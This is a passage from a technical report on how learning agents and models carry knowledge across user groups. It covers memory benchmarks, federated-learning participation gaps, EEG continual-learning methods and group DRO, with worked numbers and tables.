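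Those figures come from runs that allowed one revision after feedback. Compared with a single attempt without feedback, this raised the share of levels passed by a median of 5.3 points across 17 systems. The increase does not measure learning alone, because a successful revision corrects the current work and also unlocks levels that the agent could not otherwise attempt. All the systems went through the series in the same order, so the results do not show whether order mattered.

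*EvoLink-Bench* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) separates keeping old material from learning new lessons by running agents in three conditions. In the first, the agent lost its files and notes before every task. In the second, it kept them but could not update its lessons between tasks. In the third, it kept them and could also update its lessons if it had a way to do so. *Knowledge* tasks required facts, preferences and rules from earlier conversations, and *skill* tasks involved work such as programming and data analysis. The table shows average scores out of 100 with GPT-6.1 Terra.

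| Agent | Knowledge: reset | Knowledge: kept | Knowledge: updates allowed | Skill: reset | Skill: kept | Skill: updates allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCode | 45.3 | 81.7 | 87.0 | 57.0 | 57.1 | 63.2 |
| Prime Agent | 52.4 | 63.0 | 85.9 | 35.6 | 37.7 | 37.2 |
| Adaptive Auto-Harness | 77.5 | 90.7 | 87.6 | 50.8 | 50.8 | 58.5 |
| Codex | 81.2 | 91.0 | 87.6 | 56.6 | 56.2 | 59.6 |
| Hermes | 51.0 | 56.2 | 56.5 | 48.7 | 57.2 | 50.7 |

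Keeping old material helped every agent with knowledge tasks. Some of these tasks depend on a rule from an earlier conversation that the new request does not repeat, so an agent without memory is bound to struggle. On skill tasks, keeping the material made almost no difference for three of the five agents.

The effect of updates is much less certain. With another model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, Hermes scored 13.9 points higher on skill tasks when it could update its lessons, but the available records show no change to those lessons. DeepSeek Harness gained 7.7 points in the same comparison, although it had no means of updating between tasks. Chen and colleagues used single runs, and the runs did not always have equal budgets. Differences of this size could therefore be unrelated to learning, as could the gains of 3 to 8 points for three of the agents in the table.

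### One shared store or one for each group

With a single store of notes, the hospital's legal department benefits from everything the wards have taught the assistant, but it also receives rules that don't suit legal work. Separate stores prevent this and make private information easier to contain. However, each department then has to teach the assistant common rules again, and a new department starts without any notes.

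The right choice can differ from rule to rule. If a ward's rule fits another department with probability p, sharing it is worthwhile when

p × benefit when it fits > (1 − p) × harm when it does not

A rule that saves five minutes when it fits and wastes an hour when it doesn't has to fit more than 12 times out of 13 to save time overall. A rule about date formats might meet that standard, but the rule about medication lists would not, because one mistake can expose a patient's records.

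The hospital could therefore give each department its own store of notes and add a shared one. New rules would start in a department's store and move to the shared one after several departments had confirmed them. This resembles partial pooling, except that an agent usually has to follow a rule fully or not at all, while it can move an estimate part of the way towards an average.

None of the experiments in this section compares shared and separate stores for the same groups, but Tablan and colleagues provide indirect evidence. Their memory system can keep separate stores, but they used one for all 97 banking tasks, so even in the first round an agent facing a later task could find rules from earlier ones. In that round, Mistral Large solved six tasks without notes, five with verdicts and nine with corrections. Claude Sonnet 5 solved 22 without notes and 26 with corrections. Sharing rules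 among these tasks thus made little difference, probably because each depended on a different bank policy. Departments whose work overlaps could gain more from sharing, but rules that almost fit could also do them more harm.

Separate stores also take more maintenance. In *Toward User-Conditioned Evaluation of Personal LLM Agents under Temporal Interventions*, Qian, Yu and colleagues (2026) describe a statistics tool whose command format changes. The assistant may fail once and recover for a user with few notes, but the same change may break several kinds of work for a user with many saved commands and reporting skills. None of the 15 benchmarks they examined met all their conditions for testing this, such as applying one change to users with different stored material. If the hospital changed its discharge procedure, it would similarly have to find and test the affected rules in every department's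 store.

The hospital could compare these designs directly and fairly easily by replaying the same requests with a shared store, separate stores and a combination of the two, and filling in a score matrix for each. Since the notes are files, it could copy them before every test and restore them afterwards, so that testing one department would not change the notes used to test the next.

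## What carries over to a population the agent has never met

The office assistant's score on the harbour clerks combines two losses. It does worse partly because it learned too little about the familiar professions, which would also lower its score on nurses it has never worked with. The rest of the loss comes from the clerks being a new group.

### The participation gap

Yuan, Morningstar and colleagues (2021), in *What Do We Mean by Generalization in Federated Learning?*, separate these losses. They call the groups that supply training data *participating clients*, and define

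out-of-sample gap = loss on new data from participating clients − loss on their training data

participation gap = loss on new clients − loss on new data from participating clients

To measure both gaps, they hold out 20% of the clients entirely, then 20% of the data from each remaining client. Holding out only clients would give only the sum of the two gaps, and holding out only data would miss the gap between clients seen in training and new ones.

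The table shows their results for models trained by federated learning. Scores are accuracies in per cent, and the gaps are in points.

| Task | Training data | New data, same clients | New clients | Out-of-sample gap | Participation gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 100.0 | 99.6 | 98.9 | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| Handwritten digits and letters | 91.8 | 86.3 | 85.4 | 5.5 | 0.9 |
| Photographs, 10 categories | 97.5 | 83.3 | 81.6 | 14.2 | 1.7 |
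| Photographs, 100 categories | 99.8 | 57.2 | 54.2 | 42.6 | 3.0 |
| Next character in Shakespeare | 58.8 | 56.5 | 56.2 | 2.3 | 0.3 |
| Next word on Stack Overflow | 26.4 | 25.5 | 25.2 | 0.9 | 0.3 |

A small participation gap can still be a large relative increase in errors. On the digits, the error rate rises from 0.4% for writers who took part in training to 1.1% for new writers, so the model is almost three times as likely to misread a new writer's digits. Gaps of 0.4 to 4.3 points remained when the researchers trained on all the data in one place, so federated averaging is not the cause.

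The participation gap depends heavily on how experimenters divide the data among clients. Many studies split an ordinary dataset among invented clients by giving each an uneven mix of categories. When Yuan and colleagues did this with the digits, the gap almost vanished. A client with many sevens and few fours still has sevens that look like everyone else's. Dividing the digits by writer produced a clear gap. The photographs have no natural owners, so the researchers gave each client pictures that resembled one another. The earlier comparison of FedAvg, SCAFFOLD and FedMoSWA used uneven mixes of categories, so it provides little evidence about clients whose examples of the same category differ.

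Yuan and colleagues also found that accuracy tended to fall further among the worst-served new clients. For the digits, the client at the 5th percentile scored 100% among clients that had participated and 91.7% among those that had not. But that difference could be a single mistake in twelve images, and the pattern was reversed for the photographs in 100 categories, where the gap was 4.4 points at the 75th percentile and 0.5 at the 5th.

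### Why a small gap can accompany poor service

The one-number model shows what each gap depends on. Suppose the assistant learns from *n* users in each of *G* professions and gives everyone answers of the same average length. If the loss is the squared distance from a user's preference, then

out-of-sample gap = 2σ²/(nG)

participation gap = 2τ²/G

where σ² and τ² are again the variances within and among professions. The factor of 2 arises because each contributor pulls the average towards itself, which lowers its own loss and raises everyone else's by the same expected amount.

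With both variances at 1, 20 professions with 50 users each give an out-of-sample gap of 0.002 and a participation gap of 0.1. Doubling the number of users in each profession halves the out-of-sample gap but doesn't change the participation gap. If the company can survey only 1,000 users in total, surveying 200 users in each of five professions gives a participation gap of 0.4, while surveying five users in each of 200 professions gives 0.01.

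With complete pooling, the average squared error for a new profession is still 1.01 after the assistant has learned from 200 professions. The gap between new and old professions is tiny because the error for the old ones is almost as high, at 1.00. With partial pooling, after 20 professions, the error is 0.02 for old professions and 1.05 for a new one. The gap is 1.03, but new users fare no worse than they would with complete pooling. Developers could shrink the gap by removing the personalisation, so they also need to report the error for new professions.

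Yuan and colleagues assume that old and new clients are random draws from one population, but real participation is rarely random. A hospital that refuses to share its records may have unusual patients, and phones that are seldom on wifi may belong to people who write differently. Holding out a random fifth of the participants would then underestimate the loss on those who don't take part. To test the assistant on a new kind of work, the company could hold out whole families of professions, such as every job in shipping, instead of a few random professions.

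### Protecting what the agent learned from earlier brains

Electroencephalography (EEG) records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. The signals are noisy and differ so much between people that researchers often treat each person as a separate group.

Peire, Li and Schuller (2026), in *Affect and Effect*, trained a small network to recognise emotions from recordings of people watching films. They used DREAMER, which has 23 people and four categories of emotion, and SEED, which has 15 people and three. They trained the network on one person at a time, with the correct labels, and held out about a fifth of the people.

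They compared plain fine-tuning with three methods that make important weights harder to change: online EWC, synaptic intelligence (SI) and memory-aware synapses (MAS). SI bases a weight's importance on how much changes to it reduced the loss during training, and MAS on how strongly it affects the network's output. In the table, the change on earlier people is the average change in accuracy on each person's data since the network learned from that person. Forward transfer is again measured against an untrained network. The last column is an F1 score, which penalizes both missed cases and false alarms and is 1 for perfect answers.

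| Data | Method | Change on earlier people | Forward transfer | F1 on held-out people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DREAMER | Plain | −0.519 | 0.026 | 0.223 |
| DREAMER | EWC | −0.244 | 0.022 | 0.246 |
| DREAMER | SI | −0.308 | 0.022 | 0.231 |
| DREAMER | MAS | −0.397 | 0.018 | 0.230 |
| SEED | Plain | −0.299 | 0.151 | 0.458 |
| SEED | EWC | −0.143 | 0.171 | 0.442 |
| SEED | SI | −0.193 | 0.158 | 0.426 |
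| SEED | MAS | −0.209 | 0.160 | 0.422 |

EWC halved the accuracy lost on earlier people, but the network learned less from each person. Adding the lost accuracy back to the final averages suggests that EWC lowered accuracy on the current person by about 20 points on DREAMER and 15 on SEED. No method significantly improved forward transfer or consistently helped with held-out people.

In these results, better retention did not bring better generalisation. The evidence that it harmed generalisation is weaker, because the differences on held-out people are small compared with the variation between runs. On DREAMER, every method scored close to chance, so there was little useful knowledge to carry over.

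Peire and colleagues offer several explanations. Successive people often pulled the weights in opposite directions, and the penalties kept accumulating, so later people changed the network less. Noise can also make a weight look important. EWC as they implemented it measures importance by the average squared gradient, which equals

(average gradient)² + variance of the gradient

A weight whose gradient is always 1 has an importance of 1. A weight whose gradient alternates between 2 and −2 has an importance of 4, although its average gradient is zero. EWC would protect the second weight four times as strongly.

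The order of the people mattered too. When the researchers changed only the training order, keeping the same training people and the same held-out person from SEED, EWC's F1 score ranged from 0.32 to 0.59. Plain fine-tuning, which has no penalties, ranged from 0.40 to 0.59, and both methods averaged 0.48. The researchers attribute EWC's sensitivity to penalties that lock in what the network learned from the first people, but learning from one person at a time seems to make the result depend on order even without penalties.

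### Adapting to new people without labels

In *BrainUICL*, Zhou (2025) describes a method for adapting an EEG model to a series of people without labels. Zhou claims that it improves performance both on each new person and on people the model has not yet encountered.

BrainUICL starts with a model trained on labelled recordings from many people. For each new person, it copies the model and trains the copy to predict parts of that person's signal from other parts, which needs no labels. The copy then labels the person's recordings, and only the high-confidence labels are kept. The main model trains on the recordings with these labels and on stored examples, most of them from the original group of people.

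*Adaptive Data Compression and Reconstruction for Memory-Bounded EEG Continual Learning* (Xie, 2026) builds on this with a method called ADaCoRe, which compresses the stored recordings but keeps their most distinctive moments at full resolution. It needs 5% to 15% of BrainUICL's storage. The table shows percentage accuracy on people the model has not yet adapted to.

| Method | Sleep stages | Nine emotions | Imagined movements |
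|---|---|---|---|
| EWC | 68.4 | 33.4 | 46.3 |
| BrainUICL | 74.0 | 36.0 | 48.7 |
| ADaCoRe | 75.5 | 51.4 | 72.2 |

Xie calls this measure "stability", but it concerns people the model has not yet met, so it counts as generalisation in this report. The main text describes a fixed set of held-out people, while the appendix defines the measure over people later in the sequence, a set that shrinks as training proceeds. On imagined movements, ADaCoRe scores 72.2% with people it has not adapted to and 61.7% with those it has just adapted to. This difference is hard to interpret without knowing whether some people were easier than others. The comparison leaves out the original model without adaptation, so it shows which method did best but not whether adapting helped.

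Compression explains little of the large improvement on the emotion data. After adaptation to each new person, BrainUICL scored 40.3%, while ADaCoRe scored 54.3% without compression and 55.6% with it. The choice of stored examples mattered far more. With room for 135 full recordings, storing the most typical and confidently labelled ones gave 54.5%, while storing a random selection gave 16.8%. Keeping everything gave 40.3%, so replaying more examples can be worse than replaying fewer good ones. Without this selection, a model that labels its own training data can keep training on its mistakes, as Kongsilp's shopping agent did after polite customers thanked it for failures.

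*SPICED* (Zhou, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) does include the unadapted model. The method stores a separate model and a set of examples for each person. For a new person, it finds earlier people with similar signals, averages their models into a starting point, and replays their examples during adaptation. It gives priority to people whose data it has often used and gradually lowers the priority of the others.

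The next table shows average accuracy on the new people when half of the people in each dataset supplied the labelled data for initial training. In every row except the first, the model adapted to each person's unlabelled recordings before the test.

| Method | Sleep stages | Nine emotions | Imagined movements |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 65.0 | 43.4 | 47.9 |
| EWC | 72.5 | 48.7 | 50.2 |
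| BrainUICL | 73.6 | 20.2 | 52.5 |
| SPICED | 74.5 | 48.9 | 52.4 |

Adaptation usually helped, and EWC nearly matched SPICED on the emotion task. BrainUICL did well on the other two tasks, but its score on the emotion task was less than half that of the unadapted model. In Xie's tests on the same emotion dataset, BrainUICL beat EWC, so the ranking of methods can change with the experimental setup even within this line of work.

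SPICED's results hardly varied with the order in which it learned from people, with standard deviations of 0.1 to 1.4 points. Starting from the models of several similar people, instead of from the latest model, probably reduces this variation. But each of these scores is an average over dozens of people, and such averages vary less than scores for a single person, which Peire and colleagues report.

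### Why the EEG studies seem to disagree

Much of the disagreement comes from what the researchers measured. Peire and colleagues tested whether EWC improved zero-shot performance compared with plain fine-tuning. Zhou and colleagues tested the model on people it had already adapted to, and did not include plain fine-tuning. EWC could therefore beat an unadapted model in Zhou and colleagues' study but fail to improve zero-shot performance in Peire and colleagues' study.

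The starting points also differed. Peire and colleagues' network learned its first task from one person, then moved to the next. The other methods began with dozens of people's data mixed together, so a network can learn what people have in common before it trains on them one at a time. This mixed start probably explains much of the difference, and it resembles the advantage of shuffled training in the earlier digit experiment.

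Missing labels cannot explain the poorer results, because Peire and colleagues' network received correct labels throughout, while the more successful methods had to guess them. The task explains some of the difference, because sleep stages are easier to recognise than emotions, but not all of it, since SPICED also improved on the unadapted model for emotions. To separate the remaining causes, researchers could start plain fine-tuning, EWC and replay from the same pretrained model and test each one on the same held-out people before and after adaptation.

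### More groups, and more different groups

Accuracy on new clients rose steadily as Yuan and colleagues added participating clients. More clients also meant more data, so they ran another experiment with the total number of digits fixed, ranging from 5% of the writers supplying 128 digits each to 80% supplying eight each. The model did better with many writers, both on new writers and on new digits from the writers it had trained on. Adding a writer can therefore help more than adding digits from writers already in the data, as the formulas for the two gaps predict.

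The SPICED experiments show a similar trend, but they are less controlled because the amount of data and the people left for testing changed along with the number of people in the initial training. On the emotion data, the unadapted model's accuracy rose from 23.5% to 43.4% as the share of people in the initial training grew from 10% to 50%. On sleep stages, accuracy fell from 73.5% to 65.0% when the share rose from 40% to 50%, so adding people does not always improve accuracy.

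The number of groups is also a poor measure of their variety. The Hanabi agent that trained with a population of self-play agents still did badly with human-like partners. Kang (2026), in *Personalized Alignment Revisited*, gives a more exact account of what variety should mean. The theory describes the value of answer *a* to request *x* for user *i* as

Rᵢ(x, a) = λᵢ · φ(x, a)

Here φ lists the features of an answer, which the system learns from all users, and λᵢ records how much user *i* cares about each feature. Suppose the features are length and technical detail. From a thousand nurses who care only about length, some preferring long answers and others short ones, the assistant learns nothing about how to judge technical detail. It can learn this from one electrician who cares about technical detail.

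Kang proves that users are diverse enough when their λs together cover every direction in the features that could change which answer is best. A simple learner that always acts on its current estimates then has a bounded total shortfall, however long it runs. Without this diversity, the total shortfall for a broad class of learners grows at least logarithmically with the number of interactions.

The theorems assume a fixed, finite set of users, and that each user's best answer beats the alternatives by a minimum margin. They therefore cover only the users who give feedback and guarantee nothing about a new one. But they suggest how learning from earlier groups could help with a new user. If the assistant has learned to recognise both length and technical detail, it only has to find out how much the harbour clerk cares about each. If clerks care about tide times, which no earlier group mentioned,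 it has to learn that feature too.

Kang's theory also suggests which groups a company should recruit for training. Ten professions that disagree about the best answer for different reasons could be more useful than a hundred that disagree only about how long it should be. The company would still have to guess which disagreements matter to people it has not met.

### Training for the worst-served group

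Instead of the average loss, *group distributionally robust optimisation* (group DRO) minimises the loss of whichever training group is worst off:

minimise over θ the maximum over g of L_g(θ)

where L_g is the average loss on group *g*. In practice, the training program gives each group a weight q_g and repeats two updates:

1. Multiply each q_g by exp(ρL_g), where ρ sets how fast the weights react, and rescale the weights so that they add up to 1.
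2. Take a gradient step on the weighted loss, Σ q_g L_g.

Groups with a high loss gain weight, so they have more influence on training. Training requires a label for the group each example came from, but using the finished model does not.

In the two-group example from the section on averaging, the shared value with the lowest average loss is x = −0.6, where the loss is 1.28 for A and 0.32 for B. Group DRO moves x to −0.33, where both groups have a loss of 0.89. The average loss rises from 0.80 to 0.89, but the highest loss falls from 1.28 to 0.89.

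This solution protects against any change in the proportions of A and B. If 90% of next year's users belong to A, the average loss will still be 0.89, whereas at −0.6 it would rise to 1.18. The average loss on any mixture of known groups is Σ q_g L_g, which cannot exceed the largest L_g.

A new group has its own loss function, so its loss can exceed this limit. Suppose group C has a curvature of 1, like A, and an optimum at 3. Its loss is 6.48 at the average solution and 5.56 at the group DRO solution, so worst-group training happens to help. If C's optimum is at −2 instead, its loss rises from 0.98 to 1.39. Both group DRO losses are above 0.89, the highest loss among the training groups.

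If a hospital hires more lawyers, the office assistant faces a new mixture of known groups, which worst-group training can prepare it for. Harbour clerks pose a different problem, unless their requests resemble a blend of what nurses, lawyers and electricians ask for. Tests that only change the proportions of familiar groups cannot distinguish between these cases. The difference can be large. In Yuan and colleagues' work on digits, changing the mix of digits produced almost no participation gap, but changing the writers did produce one.

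Group DRO can also give a group too much weight when training can't reduce part of that group's loss. Suppose B's answers contain random errors that add 1.5 to its loss at every x. The worst-group solution then moves from −0.33 to −0.78. Because of these errors, A's loss rises from 0.89 to 1.59, while the part of B's loss that depends on x falls from 0.89 to 0.09. Developers can first subtract an estimate of each group's unavoidable loss, but a small group provides little data for that estimate.

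### When the new group adapts too

In all these tests, the new group was fixed. The recordings and photographs could not change in response to the model, and the Hanabi partners did not update their weights. But people do respond to each other, and in Hawkins and colleagues' experiments both partners adjusted their words. Harbour clerks, too, would soon learn to type "unload" if "discharge" kept producing hospital forms.

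A small extension of the one-number model shows how this can change a test's result. At each round, the agent moves a share η of the way towards the user's current habit, and the user simultaneously moves a share κ of the way towards the agent's. The distance between them is then multiplied by 1 − η − κ. Starting from a distance of 1, its size after three rounds is:

| Agent's learning rate | User stays fixed (κ = 0) | User adapts quickly (κ = 0.9) |
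|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.00 | 0.51 |
| 0.1 | 0.73 | 0.00 |

The fast agent is much better than the slow one with a fixed user, but when the user also adapts quickly, the two keep overshooting each other, like two people in a corridor who step aside in the same direction. The slow agent gives such a user something steady to adapt to. Choosing an agent by testing it with fixed users would therefore lead to the wrong choice for users who adapt quickly.

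The rates in this example are extreme, and the two sides stop overshooting if they take turns, because each then responds to the other's latest move. Even so, a fixed test would underrate an agent that users can easily learn to work with. It would also miss the disruption caused by changing the agent later. Clerks who have learned to write "unload" have adapted to one version of the assistant, and an update that improves its score on old requests could make such habits stop working.

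Live scores can mislead in the other direction, because users also adapt by giving up on requests that often fail. Suppose clerks make 100 requests a week. The assistant succeeds with 90% of the 60 simple ones and 30% of the 40 about cargo, for an overall rate of 66%. If the clerks stop making three-quarters of their cargo requests, the overall rate rises to 81%, although the assistant has not improved at either kind of request.

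The company could keep the clerks' first requests as a fixed test of what carried over from other professions. To measure how well the assistant works in use, the company could randomly assign new clerks to different versions and let the clerks and the assistant adapt to each other for several weeks. It would have to count the cargo questions that clerks stopped asking as well as the ones the assistant answered.
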